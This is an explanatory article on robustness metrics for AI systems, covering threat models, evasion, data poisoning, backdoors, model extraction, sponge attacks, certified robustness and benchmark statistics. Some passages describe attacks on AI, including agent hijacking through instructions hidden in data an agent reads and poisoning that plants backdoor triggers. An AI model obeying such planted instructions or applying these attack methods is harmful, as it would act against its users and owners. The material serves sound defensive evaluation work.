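# Robustness metrics for AI systems: accuracy, latency, evasion, poisoning, model extraction and sponge attacks

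## What robustness metrics measure

Robustness is how well an AI system maintains its required performance when its inputs, data, load or users are abnormal or hostile. A spam filter is robust to misspelling if it still catches spam full of typing errors, and robust to overload if it still responds in time when ten times the usual mail arrives. A robustness metric is a defined procedure for turning the results of such tests into a number. Six metrics cover most concerns, from ordinary quality control to computer security: accuracy, latency, evasion rate, poisoning percentage, extraction fidelity and the slowdown that a sponge attack causes.

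Researchers have not settled on one definition of robustness. The survey *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) defines it as a measurement of the difference between the correctness of a system S, written E(S), and its correctness after some disturbance, E(δ(S)). This is easy to compute, but it can rank a less accurate system as more robust. For example, an image classifier that is right 60% of the time on ordinary pictures and 58% on blurred ones counts as more robust than one that falls from 95% to 80%, although the second is more accurate in both conditions. A useful definition therefore needs to include a required level of performance as well as the drop.

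A robustness metric also needs to specify which disturbances count. In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) discuss an international technical report that defines robustness as maintaining performance under any circumstances, which nobody could test. They instead ask what has to stay stable ("robustness of what") and against which changes ("robustness to what"). They compare two medical image classifiers built on the same general type of neural network. One team tested a kidney cancer classifier against six methods of deliberately altering tissue images. Another team trained a tuberculosis classifier on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American ones. Both teams measured robustness, but doing well on one test is no evidence that a classifier would do well on the other.

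### Models and systems

Most published scores measure a model, the part of the software fitted to examples, but people use a whole system, which surrounds the model with filters, rules and often other models. In *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026) built an open detector on the pattern that antivirus companies appear to follow. A program passes through up to three checks, starting with the fastest. The first looks for signatures, which are byte patterns taken from known malware, and takes hundredths of a second. The second uses a model to analyse the file without running it, which takes a fraction of a second. If doubt remains, the system runs the program in an emulator, which takes about eight seconds per file, and another model classifies its behaviour.

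Testing the file-reading model alone may understate the system's security, because signatures can stop a disguised file that would have fooled the model. It may also overstate the system's security, because an attacker can concentrate on the few files that get past every check.

Ponte and colleagues disguised 700 malware samples by adding content that left the programs working, and varied what the attacker knew. In the standard version of the system, signatures stopped about 75% of the attacks when the attacker did not know them and about 25% when the attacker did. Another version, the fastest to train, caught about 96% of malware on ordinary test files with about 1% false alarms, but its final check stopped virtually none of the disguised files that had got past the first two. More of the disguised files also reached the emulator, which slowed the system down, so an attack can add delay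 even when it fails to evade detection. All these figures somewhat overstate the detector's robustness, because the attacks were never optimised against the complete system. Waiting for the emulator at every step would have taken too long.

### Threat models and attack budgets

The fall from 75% to 25% came entirely from a change in what the attacker knew. A security score is therefore meaningless without a threat model, which states the assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge, access and resources.

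Much of the shared vocabulary comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which published a first draft, *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, 2019). The March 2025 edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), uses robustness in a narrower sense, to mean the ability to withstand attacks, and leaves out failures that involve no attacker.

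One way to classify attacks is by when they happen. During training, an attacker can poison a model by inserting or altering training examples, or by tampering with the model's parameters. At run time, which NIST calls deployment, the attacker can alter an input so that the model gives a wrong output (evasion), or send the model queries in order to copy it or exhaust its computing resources. In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a behaviour during training and triggers it at run time.

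Attackers also differ in their goals. An attack on integrity makes the system produce wrong outputs that the attacker wants. An attack on availability denies other users timely and reliable service. NIST's remaining category is privacy, which in this field includes the secrecy of the model itself. Security engineers normally call that confidentiality, and ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Threat Ontology and definitions* (2025), a specification from the European telecommunications standards body, uses that term.

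Attackers differ in how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker knows everything about it, including its training data and architecture. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing and can at most send inputs and read the answers. Grey-box attackers fall in between, like the one who had obtained the malware signatures. White-box tests probe the worst case. Black-box tests are closer to the position of most outsiders, but a good score on them may not hold once attackers learn more about the system.

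White-box testing also allows adaptive attacks, which the attacker designs with knowledge of the defence. Vassilev and colleagues describe a history of defences that looked sound against weak attackers but failed against stronger ones. In one project, researchers bypassed 13 such defences.

The attack budget is the limit testers set on the attacker. For images, it is often the size of the permitted change, which testers may measure as the number of altered pixels, the largest change to any single pixel, or the overall distance between the original and altered images. The budget can also limit the number of queries. Ponte and colleagues allowed 500 queries per attack, and Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000.

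The number of attempts matters just as much. An attack that works once in ten tries has a probability of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries. Repetition has a similar effect in tests of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as email or a web browser. NIST describes agent hijacking as an attack in which someone hides malicious instructions in data that the agent may read. When the US AI Safety Institute repeated its hijacking attacks, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%, according to *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations*, a summary by the machine-learning software company Weights & Biases.

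The choice of attack can also affect the measured success rate. The institute's successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST, gives the example of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model now several generations old. The upgrade resisted the old attacks much better than its predecessor had, but the success rate "increased dramatically" once testers developed new attacks for it.

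Agents are also the main subject of NIST's next edition. On 9 November 2026, NIST released a draft by Vassilev, Hamin and colleagues (2026), again titled *Adversarial Machine Learning*, with comments open until 18 December. The announcement (NIST, 2026) describes a focus on attacks on agentic systems and the defences against them, and a new index of such attacks. The draft also uses "SI", for "super intelligence", where the 2025 edition had "AI". The new term is now the heading of NIST's topic page *Super intelligence* (2017), revised in September 2026. Since the draft's abstract otherwise matches the old one almost word for word, "SI" looks like a new label for the same field, not a restriction to machines that outperform people.

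### The six metrics

The table takes the point of view of the system's owner.

| Metric | What it counts | Unit | Security property | Good direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Correct outputs, on ordinary inputs (clean accuracy) or under a stated attack (robust accuracy) | % of test inputs | Integrity, when an attacker is present | High |
| Latency | Time from a request or sensor reading to a usable output; tail latency describes the slowest requests | Milliseconds or seconds | Availability | Low |
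| Evasion rate | Run-time attacks that produce the wrong output the attacker wants | % of attempts | Integrity | Low |
| Poisoning percentage | Training data under the attacker's control | % of training data | Integrity or availability, depending on the attack | None on its own |
| Extraction fidelity | Inputs on which a copied model gives the same output as the original | % of inputs | Confidentiality | Low |
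| Sponge-attack slowdown (amplification factor) | Cost of an attacked input divided by the cost of comparable ordinary inputs | Ratio; 1 means no slowdown | Availability | Low, close to 1 |

Higher extraction fidelity means a more successful attack, although the word "fidelity" suggests quality. *Careful What You Wish For* (2022) separates a copied model's accuracy, which is how often it is right, from its fidelity, which is how often it agrees with the original, mistakes included. The copied mistakes are useful to an attacker, who can develop evasion attacks on a close copy in private and then try them on the original. High fidelity can therefore lead to a high evasion rate later.

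Unlike the other five quantities, poisoning percentage describes the attacker's resources. The survey *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) links the damage to the ratio of poisoned samples in the training set, but the percentage alone does not show how much damage a given model suffers. If one model loses ten points of accuracy when 1% of its training data is poisoned, and another loses ten points only at 5%, the second model is more robust against that attack.

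Metric names vary between publications, and so does whether a higher score means more or less robustness. *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?* (2022), a study of Android malware detectors, uses "evasion robustness". A score of 100% means that the detector caught every manipulated sample, so the evasion rate on those samples is zero.

Robustness metrics also differ in their denominators. HEART Library's *Evaluation Metrics*, the documentation of a testing toolkit, distinguishes robust performance, which covers all samples under attack, from adversarial performance, which covers only the samples that the model got right before the attack. Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 images correctly before an attack, and 600 of those 900 but no others correctly after it. Robust accuracy is then 60% (600/1,000), and adversarial accuracy is about 67% (600/900).

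### Metrics and thresholds

A metric gives a result. A threshold is the value of that result at which someone accepts a system, rejects it or restricts its use.

Whether a robustness metric's value is acceptable depends on how the system is used. Suppose a detector that finds people in images has a clean accuracy of 97%, a robust accuracy of 70% under a stated attack, and a 99th-percentile latency of 400 milliseconds, meaning that one output in a hundred takes at least that long. The maker of an app that sorts holiday photos could reasonably accept these values, because a missed person only leaves a picture out of an album, hardly anyone has a reason to attack the app, and nobody notices the delay. A vehicle maker could not reasonably accept them for a delivery vehicle moving at 10 metres per second, because a missed person may be a pedestrian in its path and the vehicle travels four metres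 during a 400-millisecond delay.

A system's use also determines which errors matter most. Tamponi and colleagues contrast a video filter for children, which should block some harmless videos rather than show a harmful one, with a shoplifting detector, whose operator may accept false alerts to catch most thieves. Vassilev and colleagues decline to recommend a tolerable level of risk because they consider it "highly contextual".

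### Kinds of evidence

The same robustness score can be backed by a mathematical proof or only by tests. A proof can cover every possible input within a stated limit, which no amount of testing can do, but it requires restrictive assumptions and proves nothing about cases outside them. Most defences are used because they appear to work, and Vassilev and colleagues point out that widely used machine-learning algorithms have no security proofs of the kind modern cryptography often relies on.

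Much must therefore be tested by experiment. Benchmarks without an attacker compare models under identical conditions and can show how unusual inputs or heavy load affect accuracy and speed. Attack experiments can establish that a weakness exists and roughly how much effort it takes to exploit. A failed attack is less conclusive, because a better one might succeed. Tests of whole systems are needed to find out whether a model's mistake gets past the surrounding components and does harm.

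Reports from deployed systems show the methods real attackers use, which are often cruder than those used in laboratories, but they rarely include attacks that nobody noticed. Laws and standards can establish what a provider has to test and document, but the system's actual behaviour has to be measured.

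## What can be proved about robustness

The usual proof of robustness for a classifier is a certificate, which guarantees that changing a particular input by less than some radius cannot alter the output, even if the change comes from a future attack. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly with a certificate of at least a chosen radius.

*LiST* (2026), a paper on training robust networks, explains that true robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under a tested attack. Certified accuracy is a lower bound because some inputs may be robust even though nobody can prove it. Accuracy under a tested attack is an upper bound because a better attack might lower it.

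A certificate guarantees that a model's answer is stable, but Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that a confidently wrong answer can also be certified. Certified accuracy excludes such cases, but only because testers know the right answers for their test data. Nobody has those answers for new inputs once the model is in use.

### Randomized smoothing

The most widely used way to certify large models is randomized smoothing, which replaces a classifier's answer on an image with its most frequent answer on many noisy copies of that image. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, use this procedure:

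1. Choose a noise level σ, the standard deviation of the random Gaussian noise for each colour value, and train the classifier on images with that much noise.
2. Classify 100 noisy copies of the image, and take the most frequent answer as the candidate class.
3. Classify 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how many fall in the candidate class.
4. From that count, compute p_A, a lower limit on the true probability of the candidate class that holds with 99.9% confidence. Set p_B, the upper limit for any other class, to 1 − p_A.
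5. If p_A is above one half, return the candidate class and a radius R. Otherwise, abstain.

The radius is

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. A probability of 0.5 becomes 0, 0.9 becomes 1.28 and 0.1 becomes −1.28. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64.

The proof finds the worst classifier that would give these vote shares. Cohen and colleagues show that its boundary is a flat plane perpendicular to the attacker's change. For that classifier, a change of length 0.3 shifts the noisy copies by 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 standard deviations, so the candidate's share falls from 90% (1.28 standard deviations from the boundary) to about 75% (0.68). The share reaches 50% at a length of 0.64, where the guarantee ends. No method can prove a larger radius from the vote shares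 alone.

The length here is the ℓ2 distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in colour values, with each value on a scale from 0 to 1. According to Cohen and colleagues, a change of length 1.0 could alter one pixel by all 255 brightness levels, 100 pixels by 25 levels each, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each.

The proof assumes nothing about the classifier's internal design, so it works for networks of any size. It assumes that the attacker cannot control the noise and that users get the smoothed classifier's answer, not the original's. Each certificate also has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong because it relies on sampling.

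Certification requires substantial computation. Certifying one image took Cohen and colleagues 15 seconds on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, and 110 seconds on ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. Predicting without a certificate took only 0.15 seconds on ImageNet with 100 noisy copies, but the classifier then abstained on 12% of images. The number of copies also limits the certified radius. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the certified radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ, or 1.9 when σ is 0.5.

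Noise also lowers accuracy, and certifying larger radii requires more noise. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) gives figures for one existing CIFAR-10 classifier. With σ = 0.25, its clean accuracy was 87%, and its certified accuracy was 57% at radius 0.5 but zero at radius 1.0. With σ = 1.0, its certified accuracy at radius 1.0 rose to 19%, but its clean accuracy fell to 48%.

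Sun and colleagues reduce this trade-off by choosing the noise level separately for each image. One smoothed model selects the level, a second classifies the image, and the certificate is the smaller of their two radii. Their fine-tuned system had 71% clean accuracy and certified 45% of images at radius 0.5 and 3% at radius 2.5. It covers a wider range of radii, but the low-noise classifier remains better at 0.5. Certification took about 23 seconds per image, compared with 14 at a fixed noise level.

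### Certificates without sampling

Other methods give certificates with no chance of sampling error. One is to build a network with a small Lipschitz constant L, which is the most its scores can change per unit of change in the input. If the top class leads the runner-up by a margin M, no input change shorter than M/(L√2) can reverse their order. With L = 1 and M = 0.34, the certified radius is 0.24, and computing it takes only one run of the network.

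A large lead does little to establish robustness when L is unknown. Brau and colleagues give an example of an ordinary network that has a lead of 10.2 on a CIFAR-10 image but loses it within a distance of about 0.07. On the same image, a network with L = 1 has a certified radius of about 0.24.

Networks with a small L used to be too limited for difficult tasks. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled them to two billion parameters by replacing expensive operations with simple shifts of image features and updating the weights so that L stays at 1. At radius 1.0 on ImageNet, its largest model certified 22.4% of images, compared with 14.2% for an earlier model.

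A second method works on ordinary networks. A verifier starts from the range of values each pixel could take under attack and calculates the range of possible outputs, layer by layer. If the lowest possible score for the correct class is above the highest possible score for every other class, the verifier certifies the image. The ranges are overestimates and widen with each layer, so the verifier may fail to certify an image that is robust. An exact check is possible in principle, but the problem is NP-complete for common networks, so no known algorithm solves every large case in reasonable time.

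Either kind of certificate can fail if the program that calculates it is wrong. Brau and colleagues describe work by Tobler and colleagues, who found exploitable flaws in a published certifier. In one demonstration, it certified 98.42% of the test images in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, although attacks within the certified radius succeeded on an even larger share. Separately, several methods estimate L by repeated approximation from below, so stopping early makes L too small. Dividing by that L makes the radius too large.

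### Certified accuracy against attacked accuracy

Certified accuracy has improved since 2019, when Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5 and 37% at radius 1.0. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports 74% and 64%, using a model that removes most of the noise before classification. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) compares methods under a different limit, which lets every colour value change by a small amount. The table gives some of the highest published results.

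| Images | Largest permitted change | Guarantee | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Length 0.5 | Probabilistic | 79% | 74% | *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* |
| ImageNet | Length 1.0 | Probabilistic | 79% | 64% | *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* |
| ImageNet | Length 1.0 | Certain | 41.0% | 22.4% | Hu and colleagues |
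| CIFAR-10 | Length 0.14 | Certain | 92.7% | 81.7% | Hu and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | Length 0.42 | Certain | 92.7% | 55.8% | Hu and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 levels out of 255 for every colour value | Certain | 54.8% | 40.4% | Melis and colleagues |

The last row allows a much larger change than the other CIFAR-10 rows. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and changing all of them by 8 levels gives a total change with a length of about 1.74.

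*VanillaBench*, a comparison of 186 models (Bunzel, 2026), reports a best accuracy of 75.3% against a standard set of attacks under this eight-level limit. The best certified accuracy is about 35 points lower, but it comes from a different model. Within one model, the gap can range from almost zero to almost all of its accuracy against attacks.

Melis and colleagues trained one network with a wide gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy, and another of the same design with a narrow gap. The first was trained on attacked images and kept 42.0% accuracy under attack. Its certified accuracy was roughly zero, since the verifier could not certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds. The second was trained to imitate the first while also keeping the verifier's ranges narrow. It scored 36.7% under attack and 35.8% certified, so its true robust accuracy is known to within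 a percentage point. But clean accuracy fell from 73.6% in the first network to 53.7% in the second.

Most of the 35-point gap therefore seems to come from the restrictions that make a network's robustness provable. For the models that score best under attack, nobody knows how much of the measured robustness would survive a better attack.

### What a pixel certificate leaves out

The certified changes are small. A viewer would hardly notice if a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels were brightened by 10 levels out of 255, but that change has a length of about 15, far outside a certified radius of 1.0. Rotating the photograph slightly or putting a sticker on the object can also change the image by much more than the radius. The classifier may handle all of these correctly, but the certificate is no evidence that it will.

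Smoothing can make a classifier vulnerable to attacks on availability. Cohen and colleagues note that an attacker who stays within the certified radius may still push the vote close to a tie, so that the classifier keeps abstaining and the user gets no answer rather than a wrong one.

Text needs a different measure of distance from images, because words do not have brightness levels. Brau and colleagues describe certificates that measure distance by the number of edits to the input, but a malicious instruction hidden in an email can add whole sentences. They also know of no one who has certified a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, through its Lipschitz constant at radii comparable to those of image networks.

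A pixel certificate applies to the model as trained, so it is just as valid when the training data was poisoned. It does not prevent model extraction or sponge attacks.

### Certified tolerance to poisoning

Statisticians studied poisoned data long before machine learning, in a field called robust statistics. Its basic measure is the breakdown point, the smallest share of the data that someone must corrupt to move an estimate arbitrarily far from its original value.

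The response times 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14 milliseconds have a mean and a median of 12. If an attacker replaces the 14 with a million, the mean rises to about 200,000 and the median stays at 12. One bad value can make the mean arbitrarily large in a dataset of any size, so the mean's breakdown point, the smallest fraction of values an attacker must replace to do this, approaches zero as the dataset grows. To do the same to the median, the attacker has to replace three of the five values, and in large datasets the median's breakdown point is about 50%.

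Below the breakdown point, the damage to an estimate is limited, but the estimate may still be wrong. If the attacker replaces the 10 and the 11 with huge numbers, the median moves from 12 to 14.

A majority vote limits damage in much the same way. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) uses one to certify classifiers against poisoning. The method divides the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each part and takes a majority vote of their predictions. A fixed rule assigns each sample to a part based on its own content, so inserting or removing one sample affects only one model. At worst, that model's prediction switches from the winner to the runner-up, which reduces the winner's lead by two votes.

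Suppose the training set has 50,000 images split into 250 parts, and that for one test image the winning class gets 151 votes and the runner-up 60. If 45 votes switch from the winner to the runner-up, the winner still leads 106 to 105, but a 46th switch puts it behind, 105 to 106. The certificate therefore covers 45 inserted or removed samples, or 0.09% of the training set. Altering a sample counts as one removal and one insertion, so the same certificate covers only 22 altered samples.

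Real margins are often smaller. Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 inserted images on MNIST, but against only nine on CIFAR-10, about 0.02% of its training set.

The proof holds whatever the poisoned samples contain, even if the attacker knows the whole procedure. It requires repeatable training, so that an unaffected part of the data always produces the same model. The main drawback is lower accuracy, because each model in the example learns from about 200 images instead of 50,000. Every prediction also requires running 250 models. Splitting the data this way would be very hard to justify for a large language model, whose abilities depend on training with enormous amounts of text.

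*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the certificates by splitting the training data into smaller parts and giving each part to several models. Bagging, a related approach, trains the models on random subsets of the data and gives probabilistic guarantees.

These methods also cover backdoors, because the certificate guarantees that poisoning has not changed the answer for a given input, even one that contains the attacker's trigger. As *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) makes explicit, the certified answer is still wrong if the trigger would also fool models trained on clean data. That would be an evasion attack, which needs a different certificate.

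### Limits on copying

The available proofs about model extraction concern how hard it can be to copy a model. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) examines what it takes to make a functionally equivalent copy, which gives the same output as the original for every possible input. The copy's weights need not be identical to the original's, because an attacker could never confirm that from outputs alone. For example, doubling the weights going into a typical artificial neuron and halving those coming out leaves the network's behaviour unchanged.

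The first theorem is that copying some small networks takes an exponential number of queries. The proof uses a network that outputs zero everywhere except inside one small box of inputs. Three neurons can check whether one input value lies in a narrow range, so 3k neurons can check k values at once. If each value has p possible levels, the box could be in any of pᵏ places, and a query that returns zero rules out at most one of them.

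With 256 levels and k = 2, there are 65,536 places to search. With k = 10, the network has only about 30 neurons in its first layer, but there are about 10²⁴ places, and a full search at a million queries per second would take tens of billions of years.

The second theorem shows that checking a copy against the original is NP-hard, even with full access to the weights of both networks. NP-hard means at least as hard as a large class of problems for which no fast general method is known. The proof uses the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of the numbers in a list add up exactly to a target. Jagielski and colleagues build one network that always outputs zero and another that outputs something else only when its input picks out such a subset. Finding out whether the two networks ever differ then means solving the subset-sum problem.

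They also cite a result by Das and colleagues that most learning-based methods of copying a network with random weights need a number of samples that grows exponentially with the network's number of layers.

These theorems show that some models are hard to copy, but not that any particular model is, so they offer little assurance to a model's owner. Trained networks may be much easier to copy than random networks or networks designed to hide a box. Jagielski and colleagues themselves copied small two-layer digit classifiers with 100% fidelity.

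An attacker may also not need a perfect copy. A program that always outputs zero would have close to 100% fidelity on random inputs, because the hidden-box network outputs zero on nearly all of them. The first theorem assumes that the attacker sees only inputs and outputs, but Jagielski and colleagues report that Batina and colleagues recovered a network's weights by measuring signals from the chip that ran it. No result here certifies a maximum extraction fidelity for a deployed model.

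### Worst-case execution time

Proofs about latency have a longer history, in the engineering of aircraft, cars and other systems that must respond by a deadline. Worst-case execution time is the longest that a program can take on given hardware, over all permitted inputs and starting conditions. Engineers rarely know it exactly, but the slowest run observed in testing gives a lower bound and a proof gives an upper bound.

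To obtain that upper bound, an analysis tool maps every path through the program and sets a maximum number of repetitions for each loop. It then uses a model of the processor to bound the time for each block of instructions, including delays in fetching data from memory. The slowest combination of blocks gives the bound.

An object detector might need 20 milliseconds for each camera image plus 0.3 milliseconds for each candidate object. If the software discards everything beyond 100 candidates, the proven bound is 20 + 0.3 × 100 = 50 milliseconds. If the most crowded test image contains 40 candidates, the slowest observed run takes 32 milliseconds. The detector would then meet a vehicle's 40-millisecond deadline in testing, but could miss it on a crowded street or when an attacker displays a pattern that the detector mistakes for dozens of objects.

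More testing gives only limited assurance. If 10,000 independent runs all meet the deadline, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.03% of similar runs would miss it. At 30 images per second, that still allows a missed deadline about every two minutes. The estimate also applies only to inputs like those tested, so it doesn't cover the unusual inputs that attackers choose.

Running time is easier to bound for many image classifiers than for language models, because these classifiers perform the same operations on every image. A language model's running time depends on how much text it reads and writes. Engineers can bound it by limiting both, but this cuts off some legitimate requests.

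Proving a latency bound requires an accurate model of the hardware and a limit on how much other programs can slow the system down. Both are hard to establish for graphics processors, whose makers do not publish every scheduling detail, and for cloud servers that many customers share. Where the analysis is uncertain, it must assume the slowest case, so the bound may be several times the usual running time, and the owner pays for computing power that is mostly idle. The bound also does not guarantee that the answer is correct.

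## Benchmarks without an attacker: accuracy and latency

Ordinary use rarely has the precise limits that a proof needs, so developers measure performance with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring procedure. Some benchmarks test normal conditions, and others test ones that happen to be harder, such as fog, an unfamiliar hospital scanner or a busy server.

### The confusion matrix

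Suppose a malware detector checks 10,000 files, of which 100 are malicious. A confusion matrix counts the detector's right and wrong decisions separately for malicious and benign files.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious files | 90 (true positives) | 10 (false negatives) | 100 |
| Harmless files | 198 (false positives) | 9,702 (true negatives) | 9,900 |

Four common metrics come from these counts:

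| Metric | Meaning | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all decisions that are right | (90 + 9,702) / 10,000 | 97.9% |
| Precision | Share of flagged files that are malicious | 90 / (90 + 198) | 31% |
| Recall | Share of malicious files that the detector flags | 90 / 100 | 90% |
| False-positive rate | Share of harmless files that the detector flags | 198 / 9,900 | 2% |

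A program that never flags anything would be right about all 9,900 harmless files. Its accuracy would be 99%, about one percentage point higher than the detector's, but its recall would be zero. Accuracy is a poor guide whenever the event that matters is rare, because the result depends mostly on the common cases.

Precision has a different weakness because it depends on how common malicious files are. If only 10 of the 10,000 files were malicious, the same detector would catch nine of them and raise about 200 false alarms, so its precision would be about 4%. On a test set that was half malware, its precision would be 98%. Recall and the false-positive rate would stay the same in all three cases, as long as neither kind of file became harder or easier to classify. Precision measured on a balanced benchmark can therefore be far higher than the detector's precision in a workplace where malware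 is rare.

Most detectors give each file a score and flag it if the score exceeds a cut-off. Lowering the cut-off raises both recall and the false-positive rate, so either figure means little without the other. The right cut-off depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

### Corruption and distribution shift

Corruption error is the error rate on inputs that testers have damaged in a controlled way. The image benchmark ImageNet-C, for example, applies 15 kinds of damage to ImageNet photographs, including noise, blur, fog and heavy compression, each at five strengths. To stop the hardest kinds of damage from dominating the average, testers divide the model's error on each kind by the error of an old classifier, AlexNet, on the same images.

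Suppose a model gets 34% of foggy images wrong, averaged over the five strengths, and AlexNet gets 68% wrong. The model's corruption error for fog is 34/68, or 50%. A relative version counts only the errors that the fog adds. If the model gets 24% of clear images wrong and AlexNet 43%, the relative corruption error is (34 − 24)/(68 − 43), or 40%. The relative version is only useful alongside the error on clear images, because a model that already gets most clear images wrong can have a low relative error just because it has few correct answers for fog to change.

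A model may learn to handle the particular computer-generated fog in a benchmark and still fail in real fog. Accuracy under distribution shift is a more realistic measure because it uses real data from a different setting, such as another hospital, country or year. The tuberculosis classifier's test on American X-rays measured this.

Several things can change at once in such a test. A different scanner may make the images look different. The mix of cases may change, which alters precision even if the model handles each case as well as before. The right answer for a given input may also change, as when a phrase that once marked an email as spam becomes common in ordinary mail. One cannot tell from a fall in accuracy alone which of these happened. Good results at one new hospital are only weak evidence about the next, since the two may differ from the original hospital in unrelated ways.

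### Worst-group accuracy

Worst-group accuracy is a model's accuracy on the group of inputs it handles worst. Suppose testers show a pedestrian detector 9,500 daytime images and 500 nighttime images. It gets 98% of the daytime images and 60% of the nighttime images right, so its overall accuracy is 96.1% and its worst-group accuracy is 60%.

After the developers retrain the detector, its accuracy rises to 99% by day but falls to 50% at night. Overall accuracy still improves to about 96.6%, so a developer who looked only at the average would release the new version.

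The average went up because it weights each group by its share of the test set, and night images make up only 5% of this one. Those weights are badly wrong for a vehicle that drives mostly at night. Worst-group accuracy avoids the problem by counting only the group with the lowest accuracy, but it can understate how well a system will perform if that group is rare in use.

Accuracy on a single group is also harder to measure. An accuracy of 60% has a margin of error of about four points with 500 night images, and about 14 points with 50. When testers compare dozens of small groups, the lowest score will partly reflect bad luck, so they should confirm it on fresh data. Testers can also only score the groups they labeled. If nobody recorded which pedestrians were using wheelchairs, the average can hide poor accuracy on them.

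### Consistency over repeated tries

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can answer the same question correctly in the morning and wrongly in the afternoon. Two measures describe this. Pass@k counts a question as solved if at least one of k tries succeeds. Pass^k counts it as solved only if all k tries succeed. If each try has an independent probability p of success, then

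pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k = pᵏ

Two models with the same accuracy on a single try can differ greatly on these measures. If one model always fails the same 3 questions in 100, and another has an independent 3% chance of failing any question on each try, both score 97% on one try. Over four tries, the first still scores 97% on both measures, while the second scores almost 100% on pass@4 but only 0.97⁴, or 88.5%, on pass^4.

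Which model is better depends on who checks the answers. Users can learn to avoid three known weak spots. Random errors are harder to anticipate, but a second attempt usually fixes them if someone can recognise a wrong answer.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how consistently models answer questions that people find easy. Google's benchmark has 544 questions, in 136 families of four closely related variants. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs, and the model has to count those in front that have no steam rising from them. In another, it has to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. To pass a family, a model has to answer all four variants correctly on repeated attempts.

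Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The five best answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be consistent. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that their individual consistency scores ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%, with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scoring highest. All five scored 100% on the lenient counterpart, family pass@4, so total inability does not explain their failures. Weaker models were far less consistent, and one scored 18.6% even though its lenient score was above 98%.

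Kelly and colleagues selected questions that models get wrong, so these percentages do not estimate how often the models fail in daily use. Each family started from a question that at least one of five models had failed at least once in four tries, and the failure had to look absurd for such a capable system. The gap between single-try accuracy and consistency is more informative than either score alone, since both scores come from the same questions. Small differences between models are less informative because, with only 136 families, a consistency score near 86% could be off by up to about six points through chance.

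Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that the most common kinds were misjudging a position, direction or path in an image (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). Letting the models reason for longer helped much less with images than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a separate set of 2,876 short-answer questions about images, also found consistent weaknesses on visual tasks that people find easy. Google's choice of questions is therefore unlikely to be the only cause.

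Small error rates matter most when a system performs many steps in a row. If each step succeeds 97% of the time and one failure spoils the whole task, a 23-step task will fail more often than it succeeds. This assumes that errors are independent and that the system never detects and corrects one. Good error-checking can make a long task much more reliable.

In all these tests, average accuracy differs from worst-case accuracy because the average reflects only how many errors there are, not which inputs they affect. A 3% error rate may be harmless if the errors fall at random on unimportant inputs, but very serious if they all fall on pedestrians at night. An attacker makes the difference extreme by searching for inputs that cause errors and sending only those, so accuracy under attack must be measured in separate experiments.

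### Latency percentiles

Latency varies between requests, and percentiles describe that variation better than a single average does. Half of all requests finish within the median (50th percentile) time, 95% within the 95th percentile time and 99% within the 99th percentile time. Modular, a company that makes software for running AI models, recommends the mean for following trends, the median for the typical user's experience and the 99th percentile for the slowest requests.

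Suppose a vehicle must process each camera image within 100 milliseconds, and its makers are choosing between two detectors. They test both on the same 1,000 images. The uneven detector takes 50 milliseconds for 980 images and 1,000 milliseconds for the other 20. The steady detector takes 80 milliseconds for every image.

| | Uneven detector | Steady detector |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 69 ms | 80 ms |
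| Median | 50 ms | 80 ms |
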